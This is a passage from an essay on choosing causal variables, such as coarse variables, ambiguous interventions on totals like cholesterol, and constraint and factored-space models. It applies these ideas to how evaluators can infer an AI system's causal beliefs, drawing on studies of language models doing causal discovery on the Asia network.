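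Whether a suitable coarse variable exists is a fact about the system under study. Sometimes there isn't one, as with total cholesterol if its components affect the heart differently. So Woodward concedes less than he may seem to when he gives up trying to show that high-level explanations are objectively better than physical ones, an aim that *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* attributes to his earlier work. An evaluator only needs to know whether they can leave out a detail without making their predictions worse, and they can often find out by holding the coarse variable fixed and varying the rest.

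### What does a labelling system believe about bleach?

Suppose an AI system writes labels for a wholesaler of household products and adds a skin warning to any corrosive product. Suppose also that it adds the warning exactly when it expects contact with the product to injure skin, so that the only open question is how finely to describe the cause. An evaluator sees it put the warning on a bottle of bleach. What does the system believe injures skin?

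"Bleach", "corrosive products" and "chemicals" would all explain that label. The belief about bleach predicts nothing about lye, the caustic ingredient in many drain cleaners, unless the evaluator treats it as the system's *only* belief about what injures skin. It then wrongly predicts that lye will get no warning. The belief about chemicals predicts too many warnings, including one for glycerine, a mild ingredient of many soaps. The table treats each attribution as the system's only belief on the subject.

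| Product | "Bleach" | "Corrosive products" | "Chemicals" | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | warning | warning | warning | warning |
| Lye | no warning | warning | warning | warning |
| Glycerine | no warning | no warning | warning | no warning |
| Cotton cloths | no warning | no warning | no warning | no warning |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the three attributions. An evaluator who tested only bleach and cotton cloths would find that all three fit perfectly, which is the same problem that the scarlet-or-cyan variable has. The mistake is easy to make because a hazardous product and an obviously harmless one look like a good pair of test cases.

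The table doesn't settle the matter either. Bleach and lye are both alkaline, so the system might be warning about strong alkalis. A descaler made with hydrochloric acid would test that. Bleach and lye are also both dangerous to swallow, so the system might be warning about danger in general. Antifreeze, which is poisonous but not corrosive, would test that. These extra cases also test for conditional irrelevance. If the system still warns when the acid replaces lye, and still doesn't warn when antifreeze replaces glycerine, the evaluator has some reason to think that it doesn't matter which product is used once it is known whether the product is corrosive.

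A fine description loses nothing only if the rule that comes with it is complete, and after a limited set of tests it rarely will be. Hitchcock's rule covers every possible weight, including weights that nobody has hung on the hook. If the evaluator followed Hitchcock and kept the product names, with a rule such as "bleach, yes; lye, yes; glycerine, no", the rule would be complete for those three products but would cover no others. To predict the label on a new oven cleaner, the evaluator would have to say what the products with warnings have in common, and that means choosing a coarser variable.

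Hoffmann-Kolss's point applies to the labels too. Suppose the system also warns that mixing a product with acid releases chlorine gas. It should put this warning on bleach but not on lye, so "corrosive" is now too coarse and "bleach" is about right. The best grain for reporting what the system believes about bleach therefore depends on which of its expectations the evaluator wants to predict.

The best description of the world's causes may not fit what the system expects, as with the controller that confused the outdoor temperature with the time of day. Wet cement can burn skin because it is caustic, so "corrosive" describes the cause well. But if the system leaves the warning off cement mix and every other corrosive powder, and we credit it with a belief about corrosive products, we will predict warnings that never appear. "Corrosive liquids" would describe its belief better, although it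 is a worse description of what injures people.

### Which grain do people prefer?

Evaluators also have their own habits when choosing how finely to describe a cause. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) mentions only one earlier series of experiments bearing on how proportionality affects people's causal judgements, by Lien and Cheng (2000), who found a strong influence. Kinney and Lombrozo's *Building compressed causal models of the world* later reported a much larger set of six experiments, with 2,364 participants, on when people accept a coarser causal claim.

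They start by measuring how much a cause variable C tells us about an effect E:

CMI(C, E) = Σ q(c) p(e | do(c)) log₂ [p(e | do(c)) / p(e)]

The sum runs over all values c of the cause C and e of the effect. q(c) is the share of interventions that set C to c, p(e | do(c)) is the probability of e after such an intervention, and p(e) is the overall probability of e. The result is the average information, in bits, that we gain about the effect by learning which intervention took place. When we replace C with a coarser variable, the information loss is the difference between the results for the two variables.

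For the four products in the table, each tested equally often, the product's name provides 1 bit of information about the warning. "Corrosive or not" also provides 1 bit, so it loses nothing. "Bleach or not" provides only 0.31 bits, because a product that isn't bleach still has a one in three chance of getting a warning. "Chemical or not" also provides 0.31 bits, so each of these two descriptions loses 0.69 bits. A poor choice of test cases can hide these losses. If the evaluator tests only bleach and cotton cloths, all three descriptions provide the full bit.

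In the first experiment, 450 adults each read a report on an invented mushroom, insect or rock. In the report on the insect, the Bricofly, 1% of larvae raised in cold tanks developed blue wings, compared with 70% in warm, dry tanks and 70%, 85% or 98% in warm, humid tanks, depending on the version. The mushroom and rock reports followed the same pattern. Participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary. When the extra detail made no difference, they rated the shorter claim (for the insect, "a warm tank causes blue wings") above the longer one ("a warm, humid tank causes blue wings") on average. At 85% the ratings did not differ significantly, and at 98% participants favoured the longer claim. The share who strictly preferred the shorter claim fell from 36% to 21% and then to 10%. The preference for coarse claims was therefore mild, since most people didn't rate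 the shorter claim higher even when the extra detail was useless.

The decision people faced clearly affected which description they preferred. In another experiment, participants chose which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock. Type-1 Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, and Type-2 Reptol helped 70%. When the manager wanted any medicine that helped at least half of patients, both types qualified, and participants rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the same claim about Type-1 Reptol. When the threshold was 80%, only Type-1 qualified, and participants clearly preferred the claim that named it. More than half of recruits failed the comprehension checks, but the pattern was similar with everyone included. It also appeared when 400 people in a further experiment described what they had learned in their own words.

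None of these participants were evaluating AI systems, so applying the findings to evaluators is an extrapolation. It seems plausible, and a little worrying, because people drop distinctions that don't matter to *their own* decision, even though the system may use them. For example, an evaluator vetting the labelling system for a shop whose only corrosive product is bleach doesn't need to distinguish "bleach" from "corrosive". But if the evaluator writes "bleach", a reader at a warehouse full of drain cleaner will learn nothing about the labels they care about.

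The level of detail people prefer also depends on the task. Kinney and Lombrozo discuss a 2017 study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people preferred concrete explanations even when the extra detail did not help predict the effect. They suggest that the results differ because those participants were explaining single events rather than describing general patterns. If so, the same evaluator might write "bleach" in a report on one mislabelled bottle and "corrosive products" in a summary of a thousand labels, without learning anything new about the system.

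Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, argue that how good an explanation is depends partly on what the listener already knows. "I was just in Rome" explains a tan to a friend who can assume it was sunny there, but not to one who knows it rained all week. "Corrosive products" likewise helps only a reader who knows which products are corrosive. Readers may also draw conclusions from how detailed a causal claim is. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, note that this detail can reveal what the speaker thinks is important. Someone who reads that the system "believes bleach injures skin" could reasonably suppose that the evaluator had asked about other corrosive products and the system had given no warning, when the evaluator had tested only bleach.

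## Can each variable be changed on its own, and in only one way?

A coarse variable is safe to use when the details it leaves out make no further difference to the effect. Total cholesterol is the standard example of one that fails this test. Most of the cholesterol in blood travels in two kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In the simplified version that philosophers use, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A doctor can raise or lower a patient's total cholesterol by changing either one, but the effect on the patient's risk of heart disease depends greatly on which one the doctor changes.

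An intervention is ambiguous if it sets a variable to a value that could come about in several ways, with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain the idea with an example in which each component is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
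| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

If we set total cholesterol to medium, the risk of heart disease depends on how we do it. The risk is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The overall rate in the invented population is about 0.48, so the same intervention could help people or harm them. We could not settle which risk to expect from medical records. Among people who already have a medium total, the rate is about 0.61, because nearly three-quarters of them have high LDL, and that matches neither 0.1 nor 0.8.

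Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways a researcher might answer: reporting both figures, averaging them using a guess about the underlying components, saying "can't tell", and reporting one figure as *the* effect. They call the last one misleading. A randomised trial would produce that kind of answer, because nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on which drug changed the total.

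### One model, three beliefs

An evaluator can run into the same problem when the causal model belongs to an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical AI predicts a patient's risk score with this rule:

change in risk = 0.3 × (change in LDL) − 0.2 × (change in HDL)

The evaluator wants to know what the AI expects if total cholesterol rises by 10 units.

| Rise in LDL | Rise in HDL | Change in risk | What the evaluator might record |
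|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +3 | "It believes cholesterol is harmful" |
| 0 | 10 | −2 | "It believes cholesterol is protective" |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | "It believes cholesterol makes no difference" |

LDL could also rise by 20 while HDL falls by 10. The total still rises by 10, but the risk rises by 8. In general, if the total rises by 10 and LDL rises by x, the risk changes by 0.5x − 2, which could be any number.

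The AI's model is the same in every row. Ana and Ben, who described a heating controller with different variables, could translate their graphs into each other and get the same predictions. The three reports about cholesterol can't be translated this way, because total cholesterol doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them. The evaluator's question was incomplete, as a question about "harm" would be, because that term covers many different events.

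An AI may answer the incomplete question with a single number. If it replies that the risk would rise by 1 point, it may have assumed that LDL makes up 6 of the 10 units and HDL the other 4. Or it may never have separated the two components and just added 0.1 points per unit of total cholesterol. Someone who sees only the reply can't tell which it did.

### When is an intervention well defined?

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes two conditions that an intervention on X must meet if we want to use it to learn about the effect on Y:

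1. The effect of X on Y is reasonably determinate under ideal interventions that we can conceive of.
2. With the resources we have, we can work out that effect from the intervention in question, either directly or by some indirect method.

The first condition can be met even if nobody can carry out the ideal intervention. Nobody can double the distance between the Earth and the Moon, but Newtonian mechanics determines what would happen to the tides if someone did. The second condition is more practical, because it depends on the available data and on what else we know about the causes involved.

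Both conditions concern a particular effect, so an intervention can be well defined for one outcome and ambiguous for another. Spirtes and Scheines give a second version of their example, in which a medium total leads to a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever component is high. Setting the total to medium now has a well-defined effect on heart disease, but its effect is still ambiguous for another disease that only HDL causes, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. An evaluator therefore has to check whether "total cholesterol" is a good variable for each outcome they ask about.

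Dong separates several sources of ambiguity because they call for different remedies. In the cholesterol example, total cholesterol is the sum of components that have different effects, and the usual remedy is to replace the total with those components. Keeping the total and holding LDL fixed wouldn't help, since raising the total would then just mean raising HDL.

In other cases, the effect of a variable depends on the context. Two habitats can have the same biodiversity but differ in how their species interact, and therefore in how stable they are. Here it does help to hold the type of interaction fixed, because biodiversity can still count as a cause of stability among ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways.

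Some variables are ambiguous because people disagree about what they are. Dong's example is race. Changing a person's race might mean changing their genes, upbringing or ancestry, depending on the account of race, and these changes could have very different effects. He concludes that researchers should avoid using race as a cause unless they can say precisely what they mean by it. The same caution seems sensible for an evaluator who swaps the names on job applications to see whether a hiring AI changes its decisions. The evaluator should report the result as an effect of changing the names before drawing any conclusion about race.

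Ambiguity isn't always enough reason to drop a variable. Dong points out that coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases, and almost any high-level cause has effects that vary a little. An evaluator could reasonably keep using total cholesterol if every realistic way of raising it changed the AI's predicted risk by 2.9 to 3.1 points.

### Does obesity shorten life?

Researchers can also get inconsistent results because their interventions have side effects. In 2008, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that interventions on obesity are not well defined. They imagined two trials that reduce obesity, one through exercise and the other through diet, and expected lower mortality in the exercise trial. They concluded that researchers who want to inform policy may do better to study exercise and diet than obesity itself.

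Dong replies that the two trials could give different results even if obesity has one definite effect on mortality. Suppose both trials reduce weight by the same amount, but risk falls by 5 points with exercise and 3 points with diet. If 2 of the 5 points come from exercise strengthening the heart, then the weight loss itself lowers risk by 3 points in both trials. A researcher who knows the size of this side effect can subtract it, so the trials may still satisfy Dong's second condition.

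Whether obesity works like this depends on how fat tissue causes disease, which researchers are still studying. If the same amount of fat does very different damage in different people, then obesity is more like total cholesterol, and no correction for side effects will help. Hernán and Taubman's argument doesn't establish that the damage varies this much. Dong adds that obesity is easier to monitor than people's habits and may be more useful for predicting mortality across a whole country. Judea Pearl has also defended obesity as a variable, by distinguishing scientific questions about what it does from policy questions about what to do about it.

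An evaluator could use the same distinction to interpret a medical AI that predicts different mortality depending on whether patients lose weight through exercise or diet. These predictions aren't necessarily inconsistent. The evaluator could describe two patients who lost the same amount of weight, one through exercise and one through diet, and ended up equally fit. If the AI predicts the same mortality for both, its earlier predictions probably differed because of fitness. If the predictions still differ, the evaluator has some reason to doubt that "obesity" refers to a single cause in the AI's model.

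### Stating how a total would change

An evaluator who wants to ask about a total can make the question precise by saying how its components would change. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal requirement for treatments such as education, GDP and calorie intake, which combine many finer components that researchers usually don't observe. The paper shows that the effect of such a treatment is generally ambiguous, and argues that every causal claim about one presupposes a probability distribution over its components, even if nobody states it.

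For the claim to have its usual meaning in a linear model, they require three things of this distribution:

- The intervention sets the components independently of their normal causes.
- The components always combine to give the stated total.
- Raising the total by one unit has the same expected effect at every starting level.

In one worked case, where the components follow a normal distribution, the effect of raising the total by one unit is

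β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ

where βⱼ is the effect of one unit of component j, and dⱼ is the average change in that component when the total rises by one. For the medical AI, this is 0.3 × (LDL's share of the rise) − 0.2 × (HDL's share). If the evaluator specifies that LDL makes up 40% of any rise and HDL makes up 60%, the effect is zero, and "the AI expects no change in risk" becomes a correct report. The shares can vary randomly around these averages without affecting the answer, because the AI's rule is linear.

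Because of the requirement about normal causes, an evaluator can't just select patients whose total is already high and check what risk the AI assigns them. Tsao and colleagues describe the equivalent step in research as mistaking a sampling technique for an experiment.

Their main concern is a statistical method that economists and epidemiologists use when they can't run experiments. The researcher finds an instrument, something that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. A famous study of how education affects wages used people's quarter of birth as the instrument. When the treatment is a total, the estimate depends on the mix of components that the instrument shifts. Suppose a change in food prices raises LDL by 6 units and HDL by 4, and the risk follows the medical AI's rule. The estimate will be that each unit of total cholesterol adds 0.1 points of risk. A health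 service that relied on this estimate would wrongly reject a drug that raises only HDL.

Tsao and colleagues find that the estimate matches the effect of an intervention on the total only under conditions they consider contrived. Roughly, either each component must affect the outcome in proportion to its weight in the total, or the planned intervention must be tuned to the instrument. A natural inference from their result is that evaluators face the same limitation, because any way of changing a total in a test changes its components in a particular mix, and the test's result applies to that mix.

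In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) set a similar requirement for causal abstraction, which replaces a detailed causal model with a simpler one. The modeller has to state how each intervention in the simpler model would be carried out in the detailed one. If doctors change cholesterol only by prescribing a few diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL, replacing those two variables with total cholesterol introduces little error. The error can be larger if doctors may prescribe any diet.

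### What goes wrong when a total sits beside its parts?

Describing patients by their LDL, their HDL *and* their total cholesterol breaks another rule for choosing variables. Independent manipulability requires that we could change each variable in a set while holding the others fixed. Woodward (2015) argues in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and he has defended this requirement under the name "independent fixability". The change doesn't have to be possible with current technology, but the requirement fails when logic, mathematics or a definition rules out some combination of values.

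If total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, no patient can have an LDL of 120, an HDL of 70 and a total of 180. *Phenomenological Causality* gives an everyday example of this problem. The hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24, so nobody can spend seven hours on each. An experiment also can't measure how an extra hour of work affects someone's health without taking away an hour of something else.

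Violating the requirement can make a variable look like a cause when it isn't one. The usual test for whether X directly affects Y is to change X while holding the other variables fixed. Suppose the medical AI's model includes a third kind of cholesterol that has no effect on risk. The evaluator raises it by 10 units while holding HDL and the total fixed. LDL then has to fall by 10, so the predicted risk falls by 3 points. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the AI believes the third kind protects the heart.

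The link can also be logical instead of arithmetical. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, imagines a woman who has a headache and is allergic to apples. Her headache has no effect on whether she gets a rash. Another variable equals 1 if she eats apples *or* doesn't take a painkiller, and 0 otherwise. At the start she has taken no painkiller, so this variable equals 1. To test whether headaches affect rashes, an experimenter gives her a painkiller, which cures the headache. But the experimenter must also hold this variable at 1, which now requires feeding her an apple. She gets a rash, and it looks as if curing her headache caused it.

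Hoffmann-Kolss suggests excluding only those variables that group together things with very different causal powers. A variable with an "or" in its definition can still be acceptable. "Eats apples or apple products", for example, is harmless because apples and apple juice contain the same allergen. Her suggestion is plausible, but an evaluator who applies it must already have some idea of which causal powers differ, and in the AI's case that is partly what the tests were supposed to reveal.

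Totals can also mislead algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, describe a case in which HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and the two vary independently. Across the whole population, the diseases are unrelated. Among people with the same total cholesterol, they are related, because someone with less HDL must have more LDL. When two variables are unrelated until a third is held fixed, standard algorithms infer that both cause the third. So an algorithm given only the total and the diseases will draw an arrow from each disease to total cholesterol, although the components of cholesterol cause the diseases. An evaluator who ran the same algorithm on an AI's predictions for thousands of patients could conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the AI has cause and effect backwards.

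A total has no source of variation of its own, since it can change only if a component changes, and this can reveal the mistake. Casini and colleagues show how to look for this feature with independent component analysis, a statistical method that separates data into independent sources. They also find that a total can be well defined in one set of variables and not in another. For example, total cholesterol is well defined in a set whose only other variable is how much dairy a person eats.

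### Causal models with constraints

An evaluator sometimes needs a total and its components in one model, for instance because patients' records mix the two. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) allows this by supplementing the usual causal equations with a list of permitted combinations of values. For cholesterol, the permitted combinations are those in which the total equals the sum of its components. This constraint determines the total, so the total needs no causal equation.

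A constraint alone doesn't tell us what happens when someone intervenes on the total. Say that a patient's diet gives her an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 60, so her total is 180, and we try to set the total to 190. The causal equations still give 120 and 60, which contradict the new total. The model has no solution, and every prediction about the intervention is trivially true. To avoid this, Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation, so that its value can adjust to satisfy the constraint. There are now several ways to set the total to 190:

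- Disconnect LDL. HDL stays at 60 and LDL rises to 130, so the medical AI from earlier predicts a 3-point rise in risk.
- Disconnect HDL. LDL stays at 120 and HDL rises to 70, so the AI predicts a 2-point fall.
- Disconnect both. Any two values that add up to 190 are now a solution. This is an ambiguous intervention in Spirtes and Scheines' sense.

If the evaluator has a specific mix in mind, such as 4 more units of LDL and 6 more of HDL, they can set LDL to 124 and HDL to 66 directly, and the total will change accordingly.

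The same notation lets us say exactly what we mean by leaving "everything else" unchanged. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, we can describe a point on a plane by its horizontal and vertical positions, or by its distance and direction from the origin. Suppose a point is 3 units across and 4 up, and we move it to 1.5 across. If we keep its height, it stays 4 units up. If we keep its direction, it ends up 2 units up, and if we keep its distance from the origin, about 4.8. If an evaluator lists the variables they disconnected, readers can tell which of these changes they asked about.

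An evaluator can use this method to state an intervention clearly, but not to decide which variables to disconnect. They have to base that decision on what they know about how a real drug or diet works, or on what they want to find out about the AI.

### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the causal graph altogether, after first showing that graphs handle definitions badly. Suppose an outcome depends only on the average of several measurements, plus some random noise. The outcome is then independent of the individual measurements once we know the average, and independent of the average once we know all the measurements. But it does depend on the measurements and their average taken together. The rules for reading independence off a causal graph don't allow all three facts at once, so no graph can represent exactly the independencies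 that exist.

In a factored space model, every variable is a function of a set of independent factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. They also generalize this result to conditional independence.

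The heating controller shows why this is appealing. Let the factors be the outdoor temperature, O, and the number of degrees the heater adds, H, and assume they vary independently. The indoor temperature is O + H, so its history contains both factors. The gap between indoor and outdoor temperature is H, so its history contains only H. The outdoor temperature therefore shares a factor with the indoor temperature but not with the gap. Ana's arrow and Ben's missing arrow both follow from one model, so neither evaluator has to give up their variable.

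Totals are just as easy to include. If LDL and HDL are the factors, the history of total cholesterol contains both, so nobody has to decide whether to put the total in the graph. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an advantage over models with constraints, which add restrictions to a fixed list of variables and lack a comparable test of independence.

The remaining difficulty is choosing the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every probability distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, and may have many others. Their theorem also concerns independence, whereas an evaluator mostly wants to know about interventions. For now, constraints are probably more useful for stating a test, and factored spaces for checking whether two descriptions of a system are compatible.

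### Whose actions count?

So far, we have counted any change we can conceive of as an intervention. The statistician Paul Holland took the stricter view that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. He would count a drug as a possible cause, but not a person's weight or race. Dong thinks this excludes too much, since scientists routinely treat properties such as mass and chemical composition as causes.

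In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Mejia also put actions first, but they let the available actions determine the causal graph. An intervention on X is supposed to affect other things only through X, but to check this we already need to know what causes what. To avoid this circularity, they begin with a set of elementary actions, the basic changes that someone can make to a system. They define X as a cause of Y if some of these actions change X but preserve the relation between X and Y, and the rest change that relation but leave X alone.

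They illustrate this with a hutch of rabbits and two variables, the total food eaten in a day and the food eaten per rabbit. Suppose there is plenty of food, and each of 10 rabbits eats 100 grams. Adding two rabbits raises the total from 1,000 to 1,200 grams but doesn't change how much each one eats. Giving the rabbits an appetiser raises both. So food per rabbit causes total food. Now suppose there are only 800 grams to share. Going from 10 rabbits to 16 cuts each rabbit's share from 80 to 50 grams but doesn't change the total, while supplying more food raises both. So total food now causes food per rabbit.

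Janzing and Mejia conclude that the direction of causation between averages can also depend on which actions are available. For example, the left dial might control the right one in one pair of dials, while the right dial controls the left one in a second pair. If we record only the average of the two left dials and the average of the two right dials, someone who can reach only the first pair will find that the left average affects the right average, and someone who can reach only the second pair will find the opposite.

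Their proposal has some uncomfortable consequences, which they acknowledge. In one example, the variables are the numbers of balls of several types in an urn, and the actions swap a ball of one type for the next type in a series. Changing which type someone can add or remove at the end of the series reverses every arrow in the graph. They accept that some readers will take this as a reason to reject the causal interpretation. Their definition also requires an available action for every variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) discusses a case with a treatment, an outcome and a confounder (a common cause of both), in which their definition rejects the graph because no action affects anything but the treatment. Its own account drops the requirement, which seems right, at least for beliefs. A medical AI that can prescribe a drug but can't change how sick a patient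 initially was may still believe that being sicker raises blood pressure.

If available actions help to determine which variables are useful, an AI system may have good reason to use different variables from its evaluator. This is an inference from Janzing and Mejia's work, which doesn't discuss how to elicit an AI's beliefs. Consider an AI that can only recommend diets, all of which change LDL by three units for every unit they change HDL. A diet that raises total cholesterol by 10 units then raises LDL by 7.5 and HDL by 2.5, which under the earlier rule increases the risk by 1.75 points. Because a 10-unit rise always has this effect, total cholesterol is an unambiguous variable for this AI, and it gains nothing by tracking LDL and HDL separately. An AI that can also prescribe a drug to raise HDL needs to track both.

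The evaluator can change the LDL figure in a patient's file without changing the HDL figure, although no diet on the list can change an actual patient's LDL alone. The edited file may describe a kind of patient that the diet AI has never dealt with, so the AI's response may reveal little about how it chooses diets.

However, the actions a system can take don't determine which causal beliefs it has. People have causal beliefs about the Moon, though they can't move it, and a language model that recommends diets may have been trained on a lot of text about HDL. The evaluator can test for such beliefs by asking about a case outside the AI's usual options, such as a new drug that raises HDL by 10 units and leaves LDL unchanged. An AI that tracks only total cholesterol should predict a 1.75-point rise in risk, as it would for a diet that raised the total by the same amount, while one that tracks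 HDL and LDL separately should predict a 2-point fall.

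## What do a system's answers in words show?

An evaluator can ask a language model about a case like the new HDL drug in one sentence and read the reply. To get a whole causal graph, researchers usually write a list of variables, ask the model about each pair, and draw an arrow wherever it answers that one variable causes the other.

Many of them use the Asia network, a small medical model from 1988, as a test case. It has eight yes-or-no variables connected by eight arrows. Visiting Asia raises the risk of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and bronchitis. A variable named "either" is "yes" if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer, and it affects the X-ray result and shortness of breath. Bronchitis also causes shortness of breath.

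### Decisions made before the first answer

Asking a model whether smoking causes lung cancer in this network assumes that a patient either smokes or doesn't, so one cigarette a week counts the same as forty a day. The prompt usually imposes other choices too. A typical one, in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025), lists the variables with their descriptions and tells the model to consider only direct effects. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, first have a language model sort the variables into likely root causes, intermediate steps and outcomes, and rule out some arrows in advance. They then take a majority vote over repeated answers and remove any loops from the final graph.

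Researchers can leave more of the choice of variables to the model. The system in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) has a model write causal statements about a field such as economics, then turns each distinct phrase for a cause or effect into a variable. This approach is rare, and most studies don't let the model propose any variables.

The list of variables also determines which answers are correct. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) tested one version of the Asia network without the variable "either" (tuberculosis or lung cancer), because it has no meaning of its own. "Either" also fails independent manipulability, since nobody can have tuberculosis while "either" is "no". The correct answer to whether tuberculosis directly causes an abnormal X-ray is no if the list includes "either", because the effect goes through that variable, and yes if it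 doesn't.

Researchers would get the wrong graph even from a perfect expert if they asked about one pair of variables at a time without mentioning the others. For example, the expert would correctly say that smoking causes shortness of breath, and the researchers would draw an arrow between the two, although the Asia network links them only indirectly. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that the number of extra arrows equals the number of purely indirect effects in the true graph. The Asia network has 10 such effects, so the researchers would end up with 18 arrows instead of eight. GPT-4, a model from 2023, made 18 mistakes on this network, and comparing that with zero instead of the perfect expert's 10 would underestimate what it knew.

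They recommend recording only the causal order, meaning which variables come earlier along the arrows. Smoking comes before shortness of breath whether or not bronchitis is on the list. The order stays the same when the evaluator adds or removes variables, but it can change when they redefine one. Ana's graph of the heated building puts the outdoor temperature before the indoor temperature, while Ben's doesn't put the outdoor temperature before the gap.

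Later models still mix up direct and indirect effects, even when given the full list of variables. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) asked three inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the direct causes in 26 networks. Of the false arrows, 31% were indirect effects, 30% joined variables that share a common cause, and only 7% were true arrows drawn backwards. Everyday language may be part of the reason. *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (2024) points out that people say "X causes Y" for both direct and indirect causes.

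Answers about pairs can also contradict each other. On a network of 20 variables, GPT-4's answers contained more than 10,000 loops, in which A causes B, B causes C, and so on back to A. Untrained people also produced a few loops, on a much smaller network. Vashishtha and colleagues removed most of the loops by asking about three variables at a time, taking a vote and deleting the least certain arrows. This is sensible for someone who wants an accurate graph of the world, but an evaluator who wants to know what the system believes should record the loops, since they are evidence that the answers don't all come from one causal model.

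### Better descriptions

Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, varied how much they told models about the eight Asia variables:

1. Only the names.
2. The names, with each variable's role and a brief description.
3. All of this, plus explicit hints about causes, hidden variables and confounding.

They asked each model twice about every pair, once for the probability of a direct causal link and once for the probability that there was none. They counted contradictory or middling replies as "uncertain". Their adjusted score combines two fractions:

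precision = T / (T + F + ½Uₙ)

recall = T / (T + M + ½Uₑ)

T is the number of true arrows the model found, F the number of false arrows it drew, and M the number of true arrows it denied. Uₙ counts "uncertain" replies where the network has no arrow, and Uₑ counts those where it has one. Suppose a model finds six of the network's eight arrows, denies one and answers "uncertain" for the other. It also draws two false arrows and answers "uncertain" for four other pairs that have no arrow. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.8, so its adjusted score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.69.

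| Model | Names only | With causal hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.293 | 0.842 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.706 | 0.824 |

GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, scored close to 1.00, though they don't break its score down by level.

An evaluator would have concluded that GPT-4.1-mini knew little about these diseases if the prompt gave only the names, and a lot if it also gave the hints. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding the variables better. The hints reveal part of the graph, so the model may have copied some answers from them. It may also have remembered some. When Kitson and Constantinou asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how recognisable each network was, it gave Asia 10 out of 10 with the original names and 7 or 8 with new ones. Names can also reveal answers, as with a variable in another network called "vaccine-induced coagulopathy", which contains a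 causal claim.

The score measures agreement with the published graph, so it tests whether the answers are truthful in Friedl and colleagues' sense, not whether they are honest. Patel and colleagues count a direct arrow from smoking to shortness of breath as a mistake, because in the network smoking acts only through lung cancer and bronchitis. But smoking also causes emphysema, which isn't on the list, so the arrow is a reasonable answer from a model that has this information.

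Every level used the same eight variables, each with the same two values, so the results don't show what GPT-4.1-mini would have answered about cigarettes per day or about lung disease in general.

### Unfamiliar names

Earlier work changed the names of the variables. In Corr2Cause, a test that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model is given correlations between lettered variables and must work out what causes what. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) reports that language models did no better than guessing on this test. It also reports that models with extra training on the task failed again when the names and phrasing were unlike those in the training set. Results were more encouraging in Vervoort and Nikolaev's own small test, where chatbots up to early 2025 could often identify causes among lettered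 events, including in cases that philosophers still argue about.

More recent studies confirm that familiar names help models a lot. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" with placeholders such as X₁ and left the rest of each question unchanged. In five small models, accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Open models from 2025 and 2026 lost between 5.0 and 9.8 points. The small models lost most on topics with well-known causal stories, such as vaccines (21 points), and almost nothing on questions whose variables already had nonsense names. However, the models had to reply with only the answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length first.

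*Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) relabelled the variables of the Asia network as animals, colours or atoms. Three methods that rely on a language model then scored only 0.67, 0.62 and 0.46, compared with 0.93, 0.94 and 0.86 with the real names. By contrast, *CausalDS* (2026) reports stable results after swapping one meaningful story and set of names for another. Scores seem to fall because the names lose their meaning rather than because they change.

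Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little sign of reasoning from causal structure. That may be right, but the models could still have causal beliefs. A model can use everything it has learned about smoking to answer a question about smoking, but it can only use the numbers in the prompt to answer a question about X₁. If it answers the first question from memory, that memory may well be the belief the evaluator was looking for. Such memories do contain causal information. In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, Mohsin, Ather and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 choose the direction of arrows that the data had left open. The resulting graphs scored 0.08 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the researchers chose the directions by coin flip.

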